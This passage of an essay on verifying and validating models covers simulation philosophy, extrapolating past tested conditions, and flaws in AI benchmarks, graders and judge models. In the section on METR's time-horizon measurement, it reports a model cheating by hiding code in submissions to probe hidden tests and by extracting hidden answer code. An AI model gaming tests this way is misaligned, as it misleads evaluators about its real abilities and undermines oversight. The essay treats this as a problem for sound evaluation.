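Numerical errors can cancel errors in the equations, just as a badly chosen parameter can. If the real fall had been 1.16 metres, the coarsest grid would have matched it exactly, and every refinement would have made the match worse. A modeller who looked at the measurements first might well have kept the coarse grid. Engineers therefore want to finish verification before they begin validation.

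The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that modellers can usually verify a program separately from validating its equations. Jebeile and Ardourel set out his argument in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*. When equations are complex and non-linear, as in a climate model, mathematicians can rarely prove that the program's output is close to the exact solution. Modellers instead check whether the equations, numerical methods and adjustments together give believable results, which they judge in large part by agreement with data. Nobody can then tell whether wrong results come from the equations or the program, or whether right results come from two errors cancelling out.

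Lenhard (2018) argues in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* that tuning and makeshift fixes blur the boundaries between a model's parts, so modellers can no longer test the parts one at a time. He also argues that a program cannot run until its parameters have values. If modellers get those values by fitting data, some comparison with the world has to come before verification.

Jebeile and Ardourel reply that modellers can verify the model again once they have settled the values. This works for the groundwater model. With the higher conductivity, the three grids would give 0.696, 0.624 and 0.606 metres, and the observed order would again be 2. The modeller can check the calculation without the measured water level, although she needed it to choose the conductivity.

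Margaret Morrison, another philosopher, thinks Winsberg underrates the available mathematics. For some methods of solving linear equations, there is a theorem that the result approaches the exact solution as the grid gets finer, provided that the error in a single step shrinks to zero and the calculated values stay within bounds. Modellers can establish both conditions without any data from the real system. But the theorem does not cover non-linear equations, which are the ones Winsberg has in mind.

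Jebeile and Ardourel side largely with Morrison because of the growing use of formal methods, which are techniques for proving mathematically that software does what its designers specified. In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket exploded 40 seconds into its flight because its software converted a number into a format too small to hold it, and formal methods can rule out errors of this kind. Their main scientific example is a storm-surge model used by the US Army Corps of Engineers. The model covers the coast and seabed with a mesh of about 1.2 million triangles, and researchers used formal methods to check, among other things, that no two parts of such a mesh are joined only at a single corner. This verifies part of a complex, non-linear model, but it does not show how close the calculated water levels are to the exact solution of the equations, which was Winsberg's concern.

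The paper concludes that how far verification and validation can be separated depends on the field, and grants that Winsberg is right about climate science. Winsberg has accepted that separation is more or less achievable in some engineering, and says engineers have told him it is essential when they simulate the safety of nuclear weapons.

### The 1994 argument that validation is impossible

Oreskes and colleagues wrote their paper when the US government was using computer models to assess Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a permanent site for nuclear waste. They argue that nobody can verify or validate any model of a natural system.

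"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (Oreskes et al., 1994) distinguishes closed systems from open ones. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, we define what the terms mean and nothing else can interfere. Natural systems are open because something outside the description can always affect the outcome. Suppose a woman says she will stay at home and work whenever it rains, but one rainy day she is out. She may have meant what she said but had a death in her family, which her statement did not allow for. Groundwater models are open partly because their inputs are incomplete. Knowing the properties of the rock perfectly would require digging up the entire region, and even drilling enough holes to sample it thoroughly might change how the water flows.

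A failed prediction doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it was wrong. Oreskes, in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, gives the example of astronomers who tested Copernicus's theory by looking for a yearly shift in the positions of the stars. They found none, and many of them rejected the theory. But their assumption about the size of the universe was wrong, and the stars were too far away for anyone to detect the shift yet.

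A successful prediction is also hard to interpret, because different models can fit the same data. For example, a groundwater model with a river and the correct conductivity predicts that pumping will lower the water level by 0.60 metres, and so does a model with no river and a higher conductivity. Measurements at a second pumping rate would distinguish these two models, but other models would fit both measurements. Oreskes and colleagues say that scientists must then choose between models on grounds other than the data, such as simplicity.

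Inferring that a model is true because its prediction came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, someone might argue that if a model is true, the water will fall by 0.60 metres, and that since the water fell by 0.60 metres, the model is true. Similarly, if a woman stays home whenever it rains, someone who finds her at home and concludes that it must be raining may be wrong, because she may have decided to work there on a sunny day.

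Adding detail to a model does not close the system. A modeller who adds the river has to estimate its flow and how fast water seeps through its bed, and each estimate adds uncertainty. As a model becomes more realistic, it gets harder to tell whether tests of it mean anything, which Oreskes calls the complexity paradox. She cites a 1973 analysis of models that track radioactive substances through ecosystems. As the models included more variables, the bias due to any one of them decreased, but the uncertainty grew because measurement errors accumulated.

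The logic is sound, but the conclusion is less damaging to engineers than it seems. Engineers use "verify" to mean checking that a program solves its equations. In their 1994 paper, Oreskes and colleagues use it to mean proving that something is true, and they accept that people can verify a model's purely mathematical parts. They object to "validate" because official bodies were using the word to claim that a model shows how the world really works. The US Department of Energy, for instance, defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

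The argument from affirming the consequent also applies to every scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore gives no reason to trust a groundwater model less than the theory of gravity. Any such reason has to come from details of the particular model, such as how many parameters its builders adjusted and how varied its tests were. Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can confirm a model to some degree, and that many different observations confirm it better than a few similar ones.

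### Validity for a purpose

Under the definition Sargent uses, a model is valid if it is accurate enough for its intended application within its intended domain. It may therefore be valid for one question or set of conditions but not another. The calibrated groundwater model is valid for predicting the water level at the present rate of pumping, but not for deciding whether to double that rate. Sargent wants modellers to specify the accuracy they need before they start building the model, or very soon after.

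He also opposes deciding validity by adding up scores for different aspects of a model. The total looks objective but depends on subjective judgements, and it is unclear how to set the pass mark. A model can pass and still have a defect that needs correcting. A high total can also make people overconfident, or be used to argue that one model is better than another.

Rykiel requires modellers to state a model's purpose, the criteria it must meet and the context in which people will use it. A model of the vegetation on Mount St Helens, for example, might assume that the volcano does not erupt, so modellers could validate it only for years without eruptions. The manager might want an agent to reduce a backlog of bugs (the purpose), with at least 70% of its repairs passing an engineer's review (the criterion), when it works on the company's own code from bug reports written by customers (the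 context). Once she has specified these, the agent either meets the criterion or does not. Rykiel complains that ecologists seldom state criteria, and often just ask readers to agree that a model "did a reasonable job".

Rykiel also responds to the 1994 paper, in which Oreskes and colleagues prefer "confirm" to "validate". He points out that dictionaries treat the words as synonyms, so the change would gain nothing. He thinks it better to explain to the public what modellers mean by "validate". He agrees that good predictions don't prove that a model has the right mechanisms, but says that validation was never meant to prove this.

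Wendy Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020) argues that evaluators should test the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, and that trying to confirm the model itself is usually a mistake. Modellers often know from the start that some of a model's assumptions are false, because they simplified on purpose. People who hear that observations have "confirmed the model" may also trust results that the observations don't support.

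She defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it that time achieves the purpose, even by luck. It is adequate for a type of use if certain users are very likely to achieve the purpose whenever they apply it in a certain way in certain circumstances. One of her examples is a model for predicting whether a storm surge will exceed hazardous levels at given places on the US coast within 48 hours. It is adequate for forecasters at the National Hurricane Center if they are very likely to get the answer right when they follow their usual procedure in their usual conditions. Unlike adequacy, which a model either has or lacks, fitness comes in degrees. A model is fitter for a purpose if it reliably achieves more of it.

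On this view, errors that cancel are not necessarily a fault. The calibrated groundwater model is adequate for the present rate of pumping as long as the river keeps flowing. Climate scientists seem to reason similarly. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some recent climate models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

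Part of the 1994 objection still holds. People have to decide how good a model must be, and they can lower the standard until the model meets it. Oreskes and colleagues quote a hydrologist who suggested that if a model cannot predict something accurately enough, one should switch to a more achievable criterion that is still acceptable. They ask who decides what is acceptable. Setting the criterion in advance, as Sargent recommends, stops people from lowering it later, but they can still choose an easy one at the start.

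It can also be unclear whose purpose counts. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy for purpose can be a poor way to evaluate data when the people who produce them are not the people who use them. Public benchmarks are also produced by some people and used by others. Jimenez and colleagues could not have designed SWE-bench around the needs of a manager they did not know, so she has to judge whether it suits her purpose.

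Judging a model by its adequacy for a purpose still requires an inference from known cases to new ones. The claim that a model is adequate for forecasting storm surges, for example, is about future forecasts and needs evidence. Parker says that the direct way to test such a claim is to check the model on a sample of the uses in question. The result is stronger evidence if the sample is large and random. Sometimes such a test is impossible or undesirable. Scientists who model how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear reactor do not want to wait for an accident to test their model. They can test it on the spread of other materials in other places, but if those places are fairly flat and the land around the reactor is hilly, good results there may be only weak evidence that the model is adequate for the reactor.

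## Predictions outside the range of conditions tested

Modellers who test a reactor model in flat places want a prediction for a hilly one. Engineers call the range of conditions in which someone has compared a model with observations its validation domain. The application domain is the range in which people will use the model's predictions. For the groundwater model, the validation domain was a single pumping rate, 10,000 cubic metres a day, but the town wanted a prediction for 20,000.

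### Inside, partly inside and outside

Suppose an engineer tests her model of a machine part at room temperature, 400 degrees and 800 degrees Fahrenheit. In the interview *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (NAFEMS, 2023), the engineering consultant William Oberkampf explains that she has measured the model's accuracy only at those three temperatures. If the part will run at 600 degrees, the application lies inside the validation domain. She then runs the model at 600 degrees and assumes that its error there is similar to the error at neighbouring points, as NAFEMS's *Validation domain* describes. This assumption is usually reasonable, but a model's simplifications hold better in some conditions than in others. For example, a model that assumes a beam bends only slightly becomes less accurate as the load grows, even between two tested loads.

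If the part will run anywhere from 600 to 1,000 degrees, the two domains overlap and her tests cover half the range she needs. The average accuracy across her tests would not show that the other half is untested.

Sometimes the whole application lies outside the range of conditions tested. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) gives the examples of a nuclear weapon in a transport accident and the catastrophic failure of a reactor's containment building. Nobody can test these physically, so every prediction about them must start from tests of something else.

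It isn't always clear which of these cases applies. The US National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* gives the example of a model that predicts how long a ball takes to fall. Experimenters drop a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball from heights of up to 60 metres, then use the model to predict the fall time of a softball dropped from 100 metres. That height is outside the validation domain. Even a drop from 40 metres may be outside it, although the softball's size and density are within the range tested, because its surface may be rougher or smoother than those of the other balls and the model has no variable for that. The manager's bugs could likewise resemble the benchmark's in length and programming language but differ in something nobody recorded, such as how well programmers had documented the code.

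### A formula that works only for small swings

School physics gives the time a pendulum takes to swing across and back as

T = 2π√(L/g),

where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For swings of up to 10 degrees either side of vertical, the true period is at most 0.19% longer than this. At 90 degrees it is 18% longer. For a pendulum one metre long, the formula gives 2.01 seconds at every angle, but a 90-degree swing takes 2.37.

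If a student times pendulum swings of up to 10 degrees and counts anything within 0.2% as agreement, the formula will agree with all her measurements. Ten thousand more swings at these angles would make her very sure of the formula for small swings, but they wouldn't show her that it is less accurate for large ones.

She could get that warning from how physicists derive the formula, without timing anything. Gravity pulls the pendulum back with a force proportional to sin θ, where θ is its angle from vertical in radians. The equation is hard to solve in that form, so the derivation replaces sin θ with θ. This overstates the force by 0.5% at 10 degrees and by 57% at 90 degrees. Because the real pull is weaker than the formula assumes, the pendulum takes longer to return, and the formula gives too short a period for large swings. A fuller calculation shows that for small swings the error is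 about θ²/16, so doubling a small angle makes it about four times as large.

### Estimating the error instead of passing the model

Easterling (2001), in *Measuring the Predictive Capability of Computational Methods*, argues that validation should produce an estimate of a model's prediction error, and not a verdict that the model is valid or invalid. He was writing at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that had to judge how weapons would perform in conditions it could not test. He writes the relation between nature and the model as

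y(x) = y*(x) + eₓ,

where y*(x) is the model's prediction in conditions x, y(x) is what happens, and eₓ is the prediction error, which varies from one trial to the next. Validation often amounts to a statistical test of whether the average error could be zero. If the data don't rule that out, the model passes.

Noisy errors make the test easier to pass. Suppose two models each predict ten temperatures, and both are 1 degree too low on average. The first model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and the second's 5 degrees, so the margin of error on the average is about 0.4 degrees for the first model and 3.6 for the second. The first model fails because its average error is clearly not zero, and the second passes. Yet we should expect the next measurement to fall between about 0.2 degrees below and 2.2 degrees above the first model's prediction, and anywhere from about 11 degrees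 below to 13 degrees above the second's.

In *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions*, Romero deals with a related problem by requiring modellers to carry the uncertainty of their experiments into every later prediction. Poor experiments may make agreement easier to claim, but they then make the later predictions more uncertain.

Easterling wants to know the error in the application, which a small error in the tests doesn't establish. One reason is that experimenters like to control their tests tightly. If they hold constant the conditions that will vary in use, the errors they see will be smaller than the errors in use. He also warns that an adequate estimate can take many experiments. In his illustration, a bias that was evident in the larger data set was not clear from the six experiments he drew from it.

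### The area between two distributions

Many models predict a spread of outcomes rather than a single value, so engineers need a way to compare two spreads. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, use the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of outcomes at or below each value. If F is the model's distribution and Sₙ is the distribution of n measurements, their area metric is

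d = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx.

Suppose a model predicts temperatures of 80, 84 and 88 kelvin (K), each equally likely, and three measurements give 78, 83 and 85 K. Because there are equal numbers of predictions and measurements, the area d is the average gap between the two lists when both are in order, (2 + 1 + 3)/3 = 2 K. It has the same units as the measurements, and for one definite prediction and one measurement it is the difference between them. It can also be large when the averages match. Three measurements of 84 K would have the same average as the predictions, but d would be (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7 K.

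However, d ignores which prediction belongs to which observation. Ferson and colleagues describe a weather model that predicts summer weather in winter and winter weather in summer. Its temperatures over a full year have exactly the right distribution, so d is zero. Such a model might be good enough for planning a year's heating budget, but not for deciding what to wear each day.

### Carrying the error to untested conditions

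A model's error can come from uncertain inputs, numerical approximation, or the model's own assumptions and simplifications. Uncertainty from this last source is called model-form uncertainty. According to NAFEMS's *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain*, it quickly becomes the largest unknown as conditions move away from those tested.

Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, show how to estimate it for conditions without data. Their example is a wind tunnel that blows air at eight times the speed of sound. If the air gets colder than 80 K it can condense, which may damage whatever is in the tunnel. The model gives 85.3 K. They want 95% confidence that the temperature will stay at or above 80 K when the supply pressure is 20 megapascals (MPa), but the experiments stop at 12. They invented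 the measurements for the illustration. The method goes like this:

1. List the uncertain inputs. The temperature of the air supply varies randomly around 1,200 K, with a standard deviation of 40 K. The effective radius of the tunnel is somewhere between 0.13 and 0.14 metres, but nobody knows where.
2. Run the model over those inputs. They choose ten radii and run it at 100 random supply temperatures for each. This gives ten distributions of the tunnel temperature, and the outermost ones form a band.
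3. Estimate the numerical error by refining the grid, as the groundwater modeller did. It comes to 0.86 K, including a safety factor.
4. Calculate d wherever there are experiments. It is 3.10 K at 7 MPa, 2.89 K at 10 MPa and 2.80 K at 12 MPa.
5. Fit a line to these values and extend it. The line is d = 3.518 − 0.0608 × pressure, which gives 2.30 K at 20 MPa. The 95% prediction interval around that is ±0.97 K, and they take the upper end, 3.27 K.
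6. Widen the band from step 2 on both sides by 3.27 K for model form and 0.86 K for numerical error.

With the widened band, the chance of the temperature falling below 80 K is between 0 and 25%. The tunnel had seemed to have a 5 K margin, but it now fails the requirement, so the researchers recommend heating the air supply more. They prefer widening the band to recalibrating the model after each experiment because decision-makers can then see how far off the model has been.

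The prediction interval gets wider with distance from the data, but it assumes that the straight line continues. That assumption fails for the pendulum. At 4, 7 and 10 degrees, the formula's errors are 0.03%, 0.09% and 0.19%. Applying step 5 to these errors gives a predicted error of 2.3% at 90 degrees, with an upper limit of 5.8%, but the actual error is 18%.

Roy and Oberkampf allow for curves other than straight lines, and a careful student might notice that the three errors lie on a curve that bends upwards. If she assumed that the error grows with the square of the angle, she would predict an error of about 15%, which is much closer. But many other curves pass near the three points, and her best reason for choosing this one would be the derivation of the formula.

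### Adding a term for what the model gets wrong

A widely used alternative puts the model's error into the equation. Bayesian calibration starts with probabilities for a model's unknown parameters and updates them using data. Oberkampf (2007), in *Predictive Capability in Computational Science and Engineering*, objects that this takes the model to be correct. The statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan had removed that assumption in 2001 with a discrepancy term. Their approach is usually written

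y = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where y is the measurement, η(x, θ) is the model's output in conditions x with parameters θ, δ(x) is the discrepancy between the model and reality, and ε is measurement error. Roy and Oberkampf's d widens a prediction on both sides, whereas δ can also shift it.

In the groundwater example, the model predicted that the water would fall by 1.00 metre at 10,000 cubic metres a day, and it fell by 0.60. If the modeller leaves the conductivity alone and ignores measurement error, δ is −0.40 metres at that rate. Her measurement fits both a constant δ of −0.40 metres and a δ that is always −40% of the model's output. At 20,000 cubic metres a day, the model predicts a fall of 2.00 metres. The constant δ corrects this to 1.60 metres, which is right, while the proportional δ corrects it to 1.20 metres, which is badly wrong.

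In practice analysts often treat δ as a Gaussian process, a random curve whose values tend to be similar in similar conditions. A common choice makes the correlation between δ at two pumping rates exp(−s²/2ℓ²), where s is the distance between the rates and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. Suppose the modeller's starting assumption is that δ is zero, give or take 0.50 metres. After her one measurement, the results for 20,000 cubic metres a day are:

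| Assumed ℓ | Correlation | Estimate of δ | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 m³ | 0.14 | −0.05 m | 1.95 ± 0.50 m |
| 20,000 m³ | 0.88 | −0.35 m | 1.65 ± 0.24 m |

With the smaller ℓ, she has learned almost nothing about the new rate and is back to her starting assumption. The larger ℓ gives a better answer, but she can't choose between them from one measurement. More measurements around 10,000 would help her choose ℓ for that range, but wouldn't show that δ behaves the same way at 20,000. Finding the river would settle the question, because it replaces the same amount of water at either rate, so the discrepancy must be 0.40 metres at both.

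### A model with a known fault

A discrepancy term helps even less when people need to predict something they have never measured. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, point out that measurements of one quantity can't calibrate or test a discrepancy term for another. They instead put the error term inside the part of the model they suspect is wrong, so that its effects carry through to everything the model calculates, including quantities nobody has measured.

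The test case in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* is a weight on a spring, slowed by a damper that works like the shock absorber in a car. The model is

mẍ + cẋ + kx = 0,

where x is the weight's position, ẋ its velocity, ẍ its acceleration, m its mass, k the stiffness of the spring and c the strength of the damping. The model treats c as constant. In the "real" system, which the researchers simulated on a computer, the fluid in the damper warms up as it works, and this changes c. The modeller has slightly noisy measurements of position at nine moments for a mass of 1 and another nine for a mass of 2. She has to predict the maximum speed of a mass of 5, so both the mass and the quantity are new.

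The researchers considered what she could conclude with three different amounts of knowledge. In the first case, she trusts the model completely and only has to find k and c. She fits them to the data for a mass of 1 and gets very precise values, with k at about 2.95 (the true value is 3). The fitted curve misses the data by only small amounts. But measurement noise was supposed to be the only source of error, and for several points the chance that noise alone would cause a miss that large was about one in a million or less. Something else must be wrong, and she can't tell how much it will matter for a mass of 5. The researchers therefore reject the model for this prediction.

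Suppose she knows that the damping part is faulty but not why. She can let c vary randomly, enough to account for the data. Oliver and colleagues say that even if the model then fits well, she still can't extrapolate with confidence, because she doesn't know whether the fault gets worse for heavier weights.

Finally, suppose she has noticed that the damper gets warm. She uses the same equations, with the same random c, but can now argue that a heavier weight should lose energy to the damper more slowly. The fluid's temperature, and therefore c, should then vary less. If that is right, the variation in c she found for a mass of 1 is larger than the variation for a mass of 5, so her prediction is cautious.

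She can also check part of the argument by applying the model she fitted to a mass of 1 to a mass of 2, where it gives plausible results. When she fits the data for a mass of 2 separately, the standard deviation of c drops from about 0.041 to 0.023, as she expected. She then predicts the maximum speed for a mass of 5, and the true value is well within her range.

The calculation is the same whether or not she has noticed the warm damper, so a better fit can't justify her extrapolation. She needs a reason to expect the model's error to stay within known limits in the new conditions. That reason usually comes from well-supported theory about how the system works. Data from tested conditions can count against that reason, as they would have if c had varied more for a mass of 2, but they can't replace it.

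Only one part of the model was in doubt, which also matters. The rest was Newton's second law and a spring she had good reason to trust. Oliver and colleagues argue that many models in physics are like this, with reliable laws surrounding less reliable parts. Engineers can sometimes extrapolate the whole model without extrapolating its less reliable parts. For instance, a new building may carry loads in an untried arrangement while the steel in each beam stretches no more than steel has in the laboratory. Engineers also need to check that the tests were sensitive to whatever the prediction depends on. Hamilton and Hills (2010), in *Relation of validation experiments to applications*, developed a method for judging how well a set of experiments covers an application in this sense.

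One simulated success is weak evidence for the method, especially since its inventors also designed the system. They admit that the process may not detect errors in the background knowledge. For example, if a heavier weight made the damper leak, tests with lighter weights would not show it. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes another way to forecast in untested settings, which relies on a similar assumption that the physics stays the same.

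### When there is no such theory

No theory predicts the behavior of bug-repairing agents the way Newton's laws predict the motion of springs. The manager can't derive limits on the agent's failure rate on her company's code from a law, so she needs another basis for predicting it.

The most direct option is Parker's, which is to check the agent on a sample of the work itself. The manager could use 50 bugs that the company has already fixed and kept private. This extends the validation domain to cover her application, and it doesn't require a theory. The National Academies' chapter has a good example from weather forecasting. In Norman, Oklahoma, a forecast that tomorrow's high will be the same as today's is within 14 degrees Fahrenheit 90% of the time. The rule uses no meteorology, but we know its error because people can check it every day. (The National Weather Service, which does use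 physics, gets within 6 degrees.) We could learn little from the same record about the rule's accuracy in a different climate.

Knowing part of the mechanism can also help. An agent can take in only so much text at once. If repairing the company's bugs means reading more code than that, the manager has a reason to expect worse results, much as the student did when she saw θ in place of sin θ. But the code being short enough is a poor reason by itself to expect success, because the agent may have other limits she doesn't know about.

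She might look for a trend instead. In the imaginary figures from the first section, the agent repaired 97% of the short bugs, 77% of the medium ones and 22% of the long ones. Someone who had seen only the first two figures and expected another drop of the same size would have predicted 57% for the long bugs. Trends can still be useful, and researchers have studied how well scores on some tasks predict scores on others, but a trend with no explanation can stop holding at any point.

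Romero suggests that a model's ability to extrapolate depends on how often people have to recalibrate it as conditions change. An agent that needs new instructions for each of the benchmark's 12 projects will probably need them for the company's code too, while it is more encouraging if one set of instructions works for all 12. But he knows of no way to measure this, or to say how far people can extrapolate at a given rate of recalibration.

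Another option is to make the prediction matter less. *Statistical Foundations for Model Validation* (Easterling and Berger, 2003) notes that engineers who can't predict a system's behaviour well enough may be able to redesign the system so that it depends less on whatever is hard to model. If an engineer at the company reviews every change and can undo it in minutes, a success rate of 52% instead of 80% is disappointing but not disastrous.

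When none of this is enough, Easterling and Berger accept that people may have to rely on informed judgement. Their example is a team that has never seen an error above 20% in a wide variety of experiments. The application is different enough that the team doubles the figure and claims accuracy to within 40%. Similarly, if the agent's success rate on each of the 12 projects had been within 10 percentage points of its overall 80%, the manager might allow 20 points for her own company and plan on at least 60%. That allowance would have been too small for the mix of bugs in the first section's example, where the rate fell by 28 points.

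## Checking graders, judges and audits against cases with known answers

The manager's second premise was that the scoring was correct. Verifying a grader means checking that it computes what its designers say it does, and validating it means checking that its verdicts reflect the quality she cares about.

Graders fail both checks in practice. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists examples. A bug in the scoring of HCAST, a set of software tasks, caused a 16% underestimate for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of answers, which caused a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Correcting the code would fix the HCAST error but not the CORE-Bench one, because the CORE-Bench rule itself was too strict.

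A grader can also apply a sensible rule correctly and still miss what people want. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Whitfill and colleagues that project maintainers would decline to merge half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. If the manager's engineers were equally demanding, they would accept about 200 of the agent's 400 passing repairs. The tests check how the code behaves on certain inputs, while maintainers may also care whether people will be able to read it later.

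### Faults in tests and answer keys

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from flaws in the models or in the benchmark. It selected 138 of the 500 bugs that its o3 model had not consistently fixed in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each bug, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 82 of the 138 bugs (59.4%).

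For 49 of these bugs, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. In one from Pylint, a code-checking tool, the tests import a function named get_annotation. The human programmer chose that name, and it isn't in the bug report, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. For another 26 bugs, the tests checked for behavior the description didn't specify. One SymPy fix corrected three problems in a root-finding function, and the tests covered all three, but the agent's instructions described only one. The other 7 had various faults.

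The 59.4% applies only to the bugs OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them, and bugs with unfair tests are likely to be among those. The 82 bugs behind that figure make up 16.4% of the full 500. This is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 bugs, and some of those may have tests that are too lenient. Auditing failures is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but someone has to examine the passes to find tests that accept faulty work.

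An earlier review, Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), gave a more favourable estimate, that 5 to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. They inspected 40 of the 85 bugs that none of the five leading agents had repaired, and judged 14 invalid. They then extended that rate to the other unrepaired bugs and to bugs that only one or two of the agents had repaired. They judged harshly to get an upper bound, yet OpenAI's minimum is well above it. OpenAI used more reviewers and a different selection of bugs, which may account for some of the gap. Still, two careful reviews of the same benchmark disagreed by a factor of about two, so it would be unwise to treat either figure as exact.

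OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, and then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all public tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true share could be higher.

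Some of the faults raised scores instead of lowering them. In 9.4% of all the tasks, the engineers judged the main problem to be tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. In the review by AI agents, the figure was 4.1%.

The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 of its 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes must be on broken tasks. If 249 are broken, as the engineers counted, the minimum is 105. Lenient tests probably explain some of these passes, and a lucky guess or a memory of the original fix may explain others. But faulty tasks can't account for all the progress on this benchmark. The pass rate was 23.3% eight months earlier, so the models gained about 417 tasks, and the engineers called at most 249 of those broken.

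Errors are also common in answer keys that experts write specifically for a benchmark. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems published by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. Human reviewers then went through the set. Epoch corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed another 12, 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

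Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models mostly unchanged. The old version was therefore adequate for choosing the better of two models, at least when they were not close, but not for estimating how many such problems a model could solve. The manager's 80% is such an estimate, so the stable ranking doesn't show that it is accurate.

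### One set of results, three scores

A benchmark's result can also depend heavily on a scoring decision that has no obviously correct answer. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

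The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
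|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ because they count cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the evaluator excludes the tasks on which it cheated.

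A program could calculate all three correctly, so verifying the program would not help anyone choose between them. The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, measures how often the model does the work within the rules. But it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get a passing result by any means. The manager would learn little from that about repairs at her company, where there is no hidden answer to find.

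Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated means assuming that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the ones it attempted honestly. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Instead, it judged from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores from OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

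### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

METR has to detect cheating before it can choose how to count it, and evaluators often use a judge model for this kind of decision. In the first section's example, the judge agreed with human engineers about 180 of 200 explanations of bugs. That agreement might be worthless. If the engineers approved 180 of the explanations, a judge that approved all 200 would also have agreed with them 180 times.

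The evaluator therefore needs to know both the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers that it fails. Suppose she collects another 200 explanations, of which the engineers consider 100 good and 100 bad. The judge passes 90 of the good ones and fails 80 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.8.

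She then runs the judge on thousands of new explanations, and it passes 62% of them. Some of those passes are good explanations that it recognised, and the rest are bad ones that it let through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With her figures, this is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70, or 60%. The judge wrongly fails 6% of all the explanations and wrongly passes 8%, so its errors almost cancel.

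The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A sample of 100 bad explanations gives the specificity to within about 8 percentage points. The corrected rate is 55% if the specificity is really 0.72, and 64% if it is 0.88. Getting more human grades would narrow this range, but running the judge on more explanations would not. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about quality and the formula divides by zero.

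Suppose the evaluator uses the same judge on a different agent. This agent's bad explanations are fluent and full of plausible detail, and the judge fails only 60% of them. It again passes 62% of the explanations, but the true rate of good explanations is now (0.62 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.50, or 44%. The two agents appear tied, although the first gives good explanations 60% of the time and the second 44%. The evaluator can't detect this problem from the judge's record on the original 200 explanations, because the first agent wrote all of them. Detecting it would require human grades for a sample of the second agent's explanations.

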